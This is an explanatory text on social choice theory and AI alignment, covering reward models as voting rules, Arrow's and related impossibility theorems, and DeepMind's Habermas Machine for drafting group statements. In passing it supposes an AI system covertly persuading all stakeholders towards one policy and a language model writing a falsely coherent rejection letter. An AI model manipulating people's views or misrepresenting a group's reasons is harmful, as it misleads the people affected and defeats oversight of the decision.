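Many institutions will use an AI system whose developers have already combined people's views, usually without choosing a voting rule. The developers' reward model gives each answer a score *r*, based on raters' comparisons. In the standard version, known as the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference determines how often people should choose *x* over *y*:

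probability of choosing *x* over *y* = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*))))

The model treats disagreement as noise around one shared scale of quality. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the comparisons come from people with different preferences, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research from June 2026, give a short proof. It works like this:

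1. Fitting adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches the observed one. If an answer won more often than predicted, a higher score would fit the data better.
2. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate against the same set of answers.
3. The order of the scores is therefore the order of the observed average win rates, which is the order of the Borda counts.

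The five policies could also be five answers that a chatbot might give about suspicious tenders, with all 55 stakeholders comparing every pair. D wins 136 of its 220 comparisons, or 61.8%, and E wins 134, or 60.9%. The reward model therefore ranks D first and predicts that about 51% of people prefer D to E, but 51% actually prefer E. Training a chatbot to get high scores would push it towards recommending D.

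The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate score for each answer and randomly chosen pairs. If the pairs aren't random, whoever chooses them can change the winner. More comparisons with C would help D, and more comparisons with B would help E.

Near-copies can have the same effect. Suppose the chatbot also produces a reworded version of B, which everyone ranks right next to the original. D gains 29 points and E gains 33, so E now wins by 167 to 165. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models naturally produce many versions of the same answer, so the problem is realistic.

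Developers can also change the rule while cleaning their data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace the raters' separate answers with the majority's choice for each pair before fitting the model. The result is the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head votes they win. E wins all four of its votes, so the recommendation would change from D to E. The developers may not have thought of this step as choosing a voting rule.

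Borda has some appeal as a rule for a chatbot because it favours answers that most people find acceptable and tends to mark down those that some people love and others hate. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. A more serious problem is that Borda can neglect people with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students may miss the information they need to pay for college.

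The same thing can happen with different goals instead of different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of answers, half of which raters had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a dangerous answer, the model preferred the dangerous answer to a safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness. They reduced this to 13% with a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer and judges the answer by the low end of that range. This model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, down from 68%.

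### When a unanimous preference loses

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option gets more points. Actual reward models can violate unanimity because they calculate scores from an answer's features, so changing one answer's score also changes others.

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, and tested fitting methods against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to reproduce the ranking formed by head-to-head majorities whenever that ranking is consistent and some set of weights can produce it. They proved that the standard fitting method and a broad family of similar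 methods can violate both axioms.

An example adapted from *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a single rater. She cares mostly about accuracy and a little about politeness. Answer 1 is much more polite than answer 2 and equally accurate. Answer 3 is very slightly more accurate than answer 2 and very slightly less polite. She ranks them 1, 3, 2. Two of her three comparisons involve a large difference in politeness, so if the total size of the weights is limited, the model fits her choices best by putting nearly all the weight on politeness. It then scores answer 2 above answer 3, although she prefers 3. Disagreement among several raters can have much the same effect as the limit, because large weights then make the model badly wrong about some raters' choices.

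More flexible models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that violations remain possible when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network of any fixed width. But they found that weighted sums satisfy Pareto optimality under idealised conditions, when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between answers are equally large. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing their comparisons carefully.

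This violation may matter more when there are few voters, because thousands of raters rarely all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply their results to written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, by treating each principle as a voter. A company may have only a few principles, so one answer will often be better than another on all of them. In the worst case, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher score.

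Ge and colleagues propose replacing the usual fitting method with a rule called leximax Copeland. It fills the ranking from the top, each time picking the answer with the most head-to-head wins among those the features allow in that position, and it never reverses a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) adds a method whose solutions also rank a Condorcet winner first when one exists.

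### How much comparisons can hide

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly a method can serve the average user. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the average utility of the best possible outcome to that of the outcome the method produces, with utilities between 0 and 1. A distortion of 3 means that users could get, on average, a third of the benefit they might have had.

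Some distortion is unavoidable because comparisons hide how much people care. In an example based on their proof, one answer out of many has a utility of 1 for 20% of users and 0 for the rest. Each of the other answers has a utility of 0.1 for the remaining 80% and 0 for the first group. Suppose people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with their utilities multiplied by 5. The 20% then choose the special answer over any other 99% of the time and the 80% choose it 38% of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half. The special answer has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but no amount of this data would reveal which one is special.

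The number 5 in this example is *β*, which measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*))

when there are many options. For *β* = 5 this is about 2.5. The Borda count can do worse than this, but never worse than the square of the bound, or about 6.4.

The guarantee gets much weaker when developers keep the trained model close to the original one, as they normally do. This constraint may rule out the best answer, leaving a choice between two others that raters mostly compared with the best answer rather than with each other. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with *β* in this setting.

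The same argument applies to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on Bradley–Terry scores fitted to users' votes. An institution that picks the top model may get one that is less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. These are worst cases, though, and don't show how much the average user of an existing model or leaderboard loses.

### Proposed replacements

Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when the trained model must stay close to the original. This method compares whole strategies for answering instead of scoring each answer. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head votes. It would always choose E with the 55 stakeholders, and would choose A, B and C a third of the time each with the cycle from the first section.

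Cycles may be common enough for this to matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that, if preferences can take any form, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% as the number of raters grows. Real opinions cluster, which makes cycles rarer, but a language model has far more possible answers than an election has candidates.

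A chatbot that answers a question thousands of times can reasonably vary its answer when people are evenly split. An authority would find it harder to tell a company that it lost a contract in a lottery. Nash learning is also vulnerable to near-copies, although exact copies don't affect it.

Other proposals keep the reward model and fix one weakness at a time. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others. This protects against near-copies, but someone must define what counts as too similar. Under fairly mild assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can reveal much more about how views differ. Developers could then aim for Nash welfare or another goal that protects the worst-off. They could also train several reward models for groups with different values, or adapt one to each user, though this risks reinforcing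 what people already believe.

Halpern and colleagues see all this as a series of design choices, from how developers collect judgments to how they train the final model. A good voting rule doesn't guarantee a good result, because training can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. A narrow majority among raters may therefore almost eliminate the minority's preferred answers.

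A public body that buys a language model usually can't change how the developer trained it, but it can ask how the developer chose the pairs that raters compared and whether the developer replaced each rater's answer with the majority's. For the 55 stakeholders, either decision could determine whether the model recommends a freeze by the head of the authority or a review by an independent auditor.

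## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Five voting rules gave the 55 stakeholders five different winners, and each rule had a flaw. Arrow proved that no one, not even a cleverer designer or an AI system, can find a rule that satisfies five modest-looking conditions at once. Later theorems set similar limits on honest voting and on the reasons a group can give for its decisions.

### Arrow's theorem

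Arrow looked for a rule that takes a profile and returns a group ranking of all the options, possibly with ties. These are his conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible profile, however odd the members' rankings are.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles. If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it also ranks A above C.
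- Weak Pareto: if every member prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- Non-dictatorship: no member's preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how each member ranks A against B, and not on where they put C.

With three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule satisfies all five.

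The Borda count violates independence. Policy D (freeze the tender) beat policy E (the independent auditor) by only 136 points to 134, so three of the people who rank the policies B, E, D, C, A could reverse the result by moving D below C, even though none of the 55 people would have changed how they rank D against E.

Each of these rules gives up something different:

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
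|---|---|
| Head-to-head majority votes | Social ordering, when there is a cycle |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Plurality | Independence and weak Pareto |
| A ranking fixed in advance | Weak Pareto |
| One named member's ranking | Non-dictatorship |

Plurality breaks weak Pareto because it ties any two options that nobody puts first, even if everyone prefers one to the other. Engineers who build a predetermined view into a system are fixing its ranking in advance. A fixed ranking satisfies the four conditions other than weak Pareto, so those four alone don't require the ranking to depend on anyone's preferences.

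### How the proof works

A group of members is decisive if, whenever everyone in it prefers one option to another, the overall ranking puts that option higher, even if everyone else disagrees. The proof starts with a rule that satisfies every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship, and finds smaller and smaller decisive groups.

1. All the members together are decisive. This is just weak Pareto.
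2. If a group gets its way on one pair of options against everyone else, it is decisive on every pair. Suppose group G prefers A to B, everyone else prefers B to A, and the rule ranks A above B. Now let G's members rank the options A, B, C, while everyone else puts B above both A and C. The rule still ranks A above B, by independence. It ranks B above C because everybody does. It must therefore rank A above C. But the people outside G could have put A and C in either order, so G alone settles A against C. The same reasoning extends to all other pairs.
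3. Any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. Split G into two parts, G1 and G2, and give people the rankings of the Condorcet cycle: A, B, C for G1; B, C, A for G2; and C, A, B for everyone else. All of G prefers B to C, so the rule ranks B above C. If it also ranks A above C, G1 has got its way against everyone else, because only G1 prefers A to C. If it doesn't, B must be above A, and only G2 prefers B to A. Step 2 then makes either G1 or G2 decisive.

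Repeating step 3 at most 54 times reduces the 55 stakeholders to a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Real voting rules avoid a dictator by breaking another condition, usually independence, so the proof doesn't mean that voting leads to dictatorship. It also doesn't show how often a rule fails. The 55 stakeholders' head-to-head votes rank the policies E, D, C, B, A without a cycle, so majority voting would have worked well for them.

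People have drawn very different lessons from the theorem. The political scientist William Riker took it to show that government by the will of the people is incoherent. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that rankings contain too little information for good group decisions. Others question the conditions. Gerry Mackie points out that independence would require the group to rank Al Gore and George W. Bush in 2000 without regard to what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the same ballot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most social choice theorists no longer read the theorem so pessimistically and study the trade-offs between conditions. That seems right, since the theorem shows that a designer must relax at least one condition but doesn't determine which.

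### Why honest voting can't always be the best strategy

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule receives people's true rankings. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that if a rule names exactly one winner for every profile, and at least three options can win, then either one member dictates the winner or there is some profile at which a member gets a better result by submitting a false ranking.

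A single stakeholder can change the Borda result by misreporting their ranking. A stakeholder whose true ranking is B, E, D, C, A could report E, B, C, A, D instead. E then gains one point and D loses two, so E beats D by 135 to 134, and this stakeholder prefers E to D.

Gibbard's result covers not just ranked ballots but any procedure in which people's choices together determine a single outcome, without any element of chance. People might give grades, divide up points, bid money or answer questions. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, someone will sometimes have no action that is best whatever the others do. An AI system that interviews each stakeholder and then names a policy is such a procedure, so better conversation can't remove the incentive to tailor one's answers.

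The theorem proves that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but it doesn't show that people use them. To use one, a stakeholder would have to know roughly how the other 54 were voting. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees also argue that some strategic votes are harmless. Nader supporters who voted for Gore in 2000 were backing a compromise they really preferred to Bush.

### When a group's reasons contradict its decision

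Groups often have to agree on reasons as well as a decision. Suppose three reviewers assess a bid, which wins only if it is complete and its price is within the limit:

| | Is the bid complete? | Is the price within the limit? | Should the bid win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts in 1986, and it became known as the doctrinal paradox. Three reviewers can answer the first two questions in 64 ways, and six of those produce the contradiction. It would therefore arise about 9% of the time if reviewers answered at random, though real reviewers don't.

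Suppose the authority asks an AI system to explain the group's decision to the losing bidder. If the system reports the majority's answer to each question, its letter will state that the bid was complete, that the price was acceptable and that the bid lost. The bidder would then have strong grounds for appeal. A language model might instead write a more coherent letter that gives the price as the reason, though only one reviewer considered it too high. That would be worse, because readers could not see that the group had no shared reason.

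List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that this difficulty isn't peculiar to majority voting. They required a rule to do four things:

- handle every combination of consistent individual answers;
- return consistent group answers to all the questions;
- count all members equally;
- base the group's answer to each question only on the members' answers to that question, in the same way for every question.

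No rule can do all of this when the questions include two independent questions and a third whose answer is yes exactly when the answers to the other two are both yes. Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later showed that giving some members more weight doesn't help, unless one of them is a dictator. Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties follows from a more general result of the same kind, because a ranking is a set of answers to questions like "Is A better than B?"

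The usual solution is to vote on fewer questions. If the reviewers vote only on completeness and price, the bid wins, although two of the three think it should lose. This also rewards dishonesty, because Reviewer 2 could stop the bid by falsely calling it incomplete. If the reviewers vote only on whether the bid should win, it loses, but the group has no agreed reason for rejecting it.

Other solutions are less useful here. The group could accept a statement only if more than two-thirds of its members agree with it, which rules out contradictions in this kind of case. But all three reviewers would then have to agree, and they don't all agree on any statement, so the group would have no views. The group could also adopt the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the reviewers' own answers, but the three reviewers' sets of answers tie.

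An authority that must justify its decisions should probably vote on the reasons and derive the result from those votes. It should announce this procedure before the reviewers see any bids, and its letter to the bidder should give the vote count on each question so the bidder can see how close each vote was.

### Preferences that fit on a line

Arrow's conditions are compatible if people's preferences have enough in common. Suppose a board must decide how many days the system may freeze a suspicious tender. Its five members want 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 days, and each likes a period less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle, and the median voter's favourite wins every head-to-head vote. Here the median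 is 10 days, which three members prefer to any longer period and three prefer to any shorter one.

The median also removes the incentive to exaggerate. The member who wants 60 days could ask for 200, and the median would still be 10. If the board used the average, the same lie would raise the result from 19.4 days to 47.4. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules satisfy the remaining Gibbard–Satterthwaite conditions when preferences are single-peaked. With an even number of voters, the board can add a fixed imaginary ballot, known as a phantom voter.

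But preferences need not be single-peaked. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. In the Condorcet cycle, each option is somebody's last choice, so none of them can go in the middle. Morreau (2025) gives this as an exercise in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. The 55 stakeholders' rankings aren't single-peaked on any line either, even though they happen to avoid a cycle.

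Discussion may help by leading people to see a choice along the same dimension, such as speed against caution, even if they still disagree about the best point on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys taken before and after deliberation are consistent with this, though the evidence is limited. Whoever leads the discussion could also suppress a real disagreement by choosing the dimension. For example, a supplier worried about false accusations might find the discussion limited to how many days everyone should wait.

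### Asking how much people care

Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought comparing one person's satisfaction with another's was meaningless. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) observes that people often overlook how heavily his theorem depends on this assumption.

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when people give each option a number, if each person's numbers are on a private scale. Escaping it requires numbers that can be compared between people, and the kind of comparison needed depends on the goal. An authority that wants to protect the worst-off only has to know who would be worse off than whom, but one that wants to maximise total welfare must compare the sizes of people's gains and losses. Both goals are compatible with versions of Arrow's conditions, because each person's scores for two options don't depend on what happens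 to a third.

Grades are a more practical version of the same idea. Each person could grade every policy as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, and the group could rank the policies by their median grades. This also satisfies the adapted conditions, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem didn't cover it. But the grades must mean the same thing to everyone. If some people call a policy "good" when others with the same opinion would call it "poor", a similar impossibility theorem applies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

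Some researchers expect AI systems to avoid Arrow's theorem in this way. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) attributes the theorem to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: that people's preferences are not comparable, and that people need an incentive to be honest. The point about comparability is fair if someone can defend the comparisons. The point about honesty confuses Arrow's theorem, which holds even if everyone tells the truth, with Gibbard and Satterthwaite's, where incentives do matter. Those incentives remain when an AI system asks the questions, because a supplier who knows that strong feelings count for more has a reason to claim to have them.

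### Lotteries, vetoes and two-way votes

The authority could remove any incentive to lie by drawing one of the 55 ballots at random and adopting its top choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter would want it to name their real favourite. But policy A would have a 33% chance of winning, although 37 people rank it last. E, which beats every other policy head to head, would have an 11% chance.

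Gibbard's later work on voting with chance implies that, with three or more options, a lottery that never rewards lying, and never picks an option when everyone prefers some other one, must pick a voter at random and choose that voter's favourite. The odds can differ between voters, but they can't depend on the ballots. Nash learning, which mixes answers when majorities form a cycle, favours broadly supported options much more than picking a random voter does, so it must sometimes reward lying.

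The group could also accept a weaker kind of consistency, which lets it call A and B tied, and B and C tied, while ranking A above C. Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions, some fixed set of members must each hold a veto. Their unanimous preference always prevails, and any one of them can stop the group from ranking an option above one they prefer. If all 55 stakeholders had a veto, every policy would tie with every other, because they don't all agree on any pair. Giving vetoes to only three directors would produce more decisions, but the other 52 people would have almost no power.

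All these difficulties disappear when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that works for every profile, treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and lets a single changed vote break a tie. But someone has to pick the two options, and an official who did so could make any of the five policies win except A.

### What more computing power can and can't change

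A voting rule can be thought of as a table with one row for each profile and a group ranking in each row. With three people, three options and ties allowed, each person has 13 possible rankings, so the table has 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 rows. There are 13 to the power of 2,197 ways to fill it in, a number with 2,448 digits. Arrow's theorem applies to all of these tables, including those nobody has thought of yet.

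Arrow's theorem applies whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network computes the result. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes research that trains neural networks on preference profiles in the hope of discovering better voting rules. Such a network can't find a rule that always satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, because none exists, but it might find one that violates them less often or only in unlikely cases, which would be useful.

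More computing power does help with rules that are slow to calculate. The Kemeny rule, for example, picks the group ranking that disagrees least with members' preferences between pairs of options. Five options have 120 possible rankings, but 20 have about 2.4 quintillion, so software needs a search method that avoids checking every one. More computing power also makes strategic voting easier, because a capable AI proxy could work out the best false ballot for its owner.

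The greatest benefit probably comes from asking people richer questions. Suppose 100 people split evenly between two policies. They could all be indifferent and answering at random, or belong to two camps with firm and opposite views. The authority can't distinguish these cases from one answer per person. If it asked everyone again a week later, about half the indifferent people would switch, while those with firm views would not. Halpern and colleagues describe several other sources of such information, including which of three answers people choose as best and how long they take to decide. An AI interviewer could also ask people what would change their minds, at a fraction of the cost of a human interviewer.

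Better questions could also show when agreement is misleading. Auditors and suppliers might both prefer automatic cancellation to a private note, the auditors because they expect the system to cancel many tenders and the suppliers because they expect it to cancel hardly any. Weak Pareto would require the authority to follow their unanimous preference, even though their predictions can't both be right. An interviewer that asked for reasons could discover the disagreement before the vote.

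### Where AI systems differ from an election

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed list of options, a fixed group of people and rankings that everyone has already formed. Many AI systems don't meet these assumptions, but this rarely makes the problem easier.

Arrow's theorem still applies when a chatbot can produce practically unlimited answers to the same question, because the proof uses only three options at a time. But nobody can rank all the answers, so a reward model has to estimate most of the scores. As the previous section explained, these estimates can reverse even a unanimous preference. Arrow's theorem doesn't explain such a reversal, because the people involved all agree.

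An AI system must also deal with cases nobody voted on. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model has to extend people's judgments to new answers, new questions and new users. A voting rule can't guide this if it is only a table matching votes to outcomes, because the table has no rows for the new cases. Plurality and the Borda count give the same results for two options, so no number of two-way votes could show which rule a group would want for three. Qiu showed how far a random sample can make up for the missing cases when each issue has two possible answers, but his extension of Arrow's theorem covers issues with more than two.

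*(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) extends Arrow's result to machine learning, with sources of data in place of voters. A hospital network, for example, might want one diagnostic model that learns from all its hospitals. The only algorithm that satisfies conditions similar to Arrow's learns from a single hospital, which is the equivalent of a dictator. As in voting, developers can give up a condition or find a defensible way to compare errors between hospitals.

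Changing views are harder to fit into the theory. The procurement officer who learned about the six rigged tenders changed her ranking while the authority was still collecting it. Arrow's theorem applies to the rankings people have when the vote closes, but it doesn't limit how an AI system may change them beforehand. This gap is serious because a system could persuade all 55 stakeholders to prefer policy A, after which every sensible voting rule would choose A and every condition would look satisfied. Checking the axioms wouldn't reveal this influence, so the authority would have to record people's views before and after they use the system. Bachmann and colleagues cite work arguing that democratic control of AI has to allow for values that change, which requires more than a better voting rule.

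Finally, an AI system can give different people different outputs. If one officer likes short alerts and another likes long ones, the system can satisfy both without a group decision, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply. This doesn't help with choosing among the five policies, because a tender can't be both frozen and open. Even where personal settings are possible, people may care about what others receive.

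Sen showed in 1970 how this leads to a different impossibility. In a modern version of his example, an office can give an uncensored chatbot to Lea, to Paul or to nobody. Lea enjoys crude jokes and would most like Paul to have it, because she thinks it would do him good. Her second choice is to have it herself. Paul would most like nobody to have it, but would rather take it himself than let Lea have it. Suppose each of them has the right to decide whether to accept the chatbot:

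- Lea would rather have it than let nobody have it, so her right puts "Lea" above "nobody".
- Paul would rather nobody had it than take it himself, so his right puts "nobody" above "Paul".
- Both would rather Paul had it than Lea, so weak Pareto puts "Paul" above "Lea".

The result is a cycle. Sen proved that no rule that works for every profile can avoid such cycles while respecting both unanimous preferences and the rights of at least two people. The conflict arises because Lea and Paul have preferences about each other's private business. An office could reasonably ignore those preferences and give the chatbot to Lea and not to Paul, even though both would have preferred that Paul get it.

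### Do the theorems make AI alignment impossible?

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to language models trained on human comparisons. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align such a model democratically, and that such training cannot achieve "universal AI alignment" because it will always violate some users' private ethical preferences.

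Mishra interprets Arrow's theorem as showing that no unique rule can train a model while treating all raters equally, but the theorem doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The Borda count treats all voters equally and always produces a ranking. Standard training does the same in the idealised case from the previous section, though it gives up independence. Developers with different voting rules can train different models from the same ratings, as the five winners among 55 stakeholders show. That is a reason to justify the choice of rule, but it doesn't prove that every choice is bad.

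Mishra's argument from Sen's theorem has a narrower problem. He imagines two raters judging three statements: that a political party is fascist, that it is not, and that the matter is complicated. One rater ranks "complicated" first, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other ranks "not fascist" first, then "complicated", then "fascist". He finds a contradiction between the raters' rights and their shared preferences, but the second rater's ranking satisfies every requirement he lists. There would be a contradiction if the first rater also had the right to choose between "fascist" and "not fascist", but it is hard to see why anyone should have that right over a chatbot's public statement. A student's wish not to see racist language in her own lessons is a better example of a private preference, but a system can often respect that wish by adjusting what it shows her.

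His weaker conclusion is sound. If people disagree and all receive the same output, some will get one they don't want. That is true of any shared decision and doesn't take a theorem to prove. Conitzer and colleagues take a more useful view of Arrow's theorem. They note that it led to a huge literature on weakening its conditions, which leaves developers many methods to choose from.

Other impossibility theorems may be harder to escape. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* discusses results in population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. Several plausible principles together imply a cycle in which each future is worse than the next. Knowing more about what people want, or how much they want it, doesn't break the cycle, because the principles conflict. This matters most for systems that would shape the distant future, and much less for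 one that checks tenders.

Mishra also recommends that developers publish their voting rules in each model's documentation, which is good advice even if alignment is possible. Given Arrow's theorem, it would be useful for them to add which condition the rule breaks and when that could change the result. For instance, if the regional authority adopted Black's method, it could warn its stakeholders that when no policy beats all the others, adding or removing a policy that nobody expects to win could change the outcome.

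## Using AI to write a statement the group can accept

A voting rule can only choose from the options on the ballot, and somebody wrote the regional authority's five policies before any stakeholder voted. Most of the 55 stakeholders might prefer a sixth, such as a five-day freeze while the independent auditor reads the file, but no voting rule could choose it. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union, even if something in between would have had more support.

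Language models can write new options in seconds. Researchers have used them to draft one statement for a whole group, and a short list of statements that covers a group's different views.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like a mediator who meets each side privately and then proposes a text:

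1. Each member of a group of about five spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. Its developers trained it on statements that earlier groups had rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that member wrote.
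4. The Schulze method, a voting rule, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the Schulze method picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a criticism of that statement.
7. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members rank them. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one.

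One question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to each other. The second model acts as a proxy for each member, so the drafts they see depend on how accurately it predicts their preferences.

### The Schulze method

The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. It also handles cycles, by taking into account how large each majority is. Suppose nine people rank three drafts, P, Q and R:

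| Number of people | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 3 | R, P, Q |
| 2 | Q, R, P |

Draft P beats Q by 7 votes to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4, which makes a cycle. The Schulze method ranks drafts by comparing the chains of victories between them, where a chain's strength is the number of winning votes in its narrowest victory. The chain from P through Q to R has victories with 7 and 6 votes, so its strength is 6. R's only chain to P is its direct victory, with 5 votes, so P ranks above R. P also ranks above Q, because P's direct victory over Q has 7 votes and the chain from Q through R to P has a strength of 5. P therefore wins.

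With three drafts, this means ignoring the narrowest victory in the cycle. In a group of five, a cycle among three drafts always leaves a tie for first place, so designers also need a tie-break rule.

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method because language models produce many similar drafts. Under plurality, three rewordings of a statement that 60% of people favour could get 20% each and lose to a rival with 40%. The Schulze method has a property called independence of clones, which prevents interchangeable drafts from splitting the vote.

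### The experiments in the UK

The research involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one experiment with 75 groups of six, one member of each group acted as mediator. These mediators were trained and offered a bonus for writing the statement that the others liked best. The participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20 words longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators were not professionals, so an experienced one might have done better.

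Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the first in 64% to 68% of final choices. To check whether people simply prefer whatever they have put more work into, the researchers ran another experiment, in which participants ranked drafts that used their criticisms above drafts that ignored them.

The groups also became less divided, with agreement rising by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The 75 groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator showed no such change. But those members didn't talk to one another, so the experiment doesn't show that the machine does better than a good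 discussion. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that private mediation may matter more than who does it.

To see how well the machine's statements represented minorities, the researchers converted the opinions and statements into numbers and measured where each statement fell between the two sides. In groups that disagreed, minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because the first draft followed the majority and the minority then criticised it. Yet people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority side in 20% to 26%.

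The final test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that statements leaning towards one side had caused the shifts.

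### Fairness and larger groups

Tessler and colleagues discuss the system's limits again in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They attribute most of its success in writing statements that people endorsed to the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the vote that combines them). This supports using an explicit social choice method inside an AI system instead of asking a chatbot for a compromise.

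The process could be unfair at any stage. The first model may never write a draft that suits the minority, because the 2024 system did nothing to ensure that the drafts varied. The second may wrongly predict the rankings of people who write in non-standard English. The voting rule may favour the majority. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

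The experiments used groups of up to five, although newer models can read a thousand opinions at once. Tessler and colleagues worry that statements for such large groups would be bland, and that nobody could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, combining those statements ten at a time, then combining the ten results. People could inspect the text at each stage. But a view held by 10% of people would have about one supporter per table, so it could disappear from every table's statement.

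### A veto for minorities

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that the Schulze method suits elections better than a search for common ground, because even a slight majority can override everyone else. The 36% weight is reassuring, but it is an average, so it guarantees nothing to any particular group.

They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral drafts and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral drafts as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting draft, the Schulze method selects it. Independence of clones contributes to this result because it makes the 99 neutral drafts count as one.

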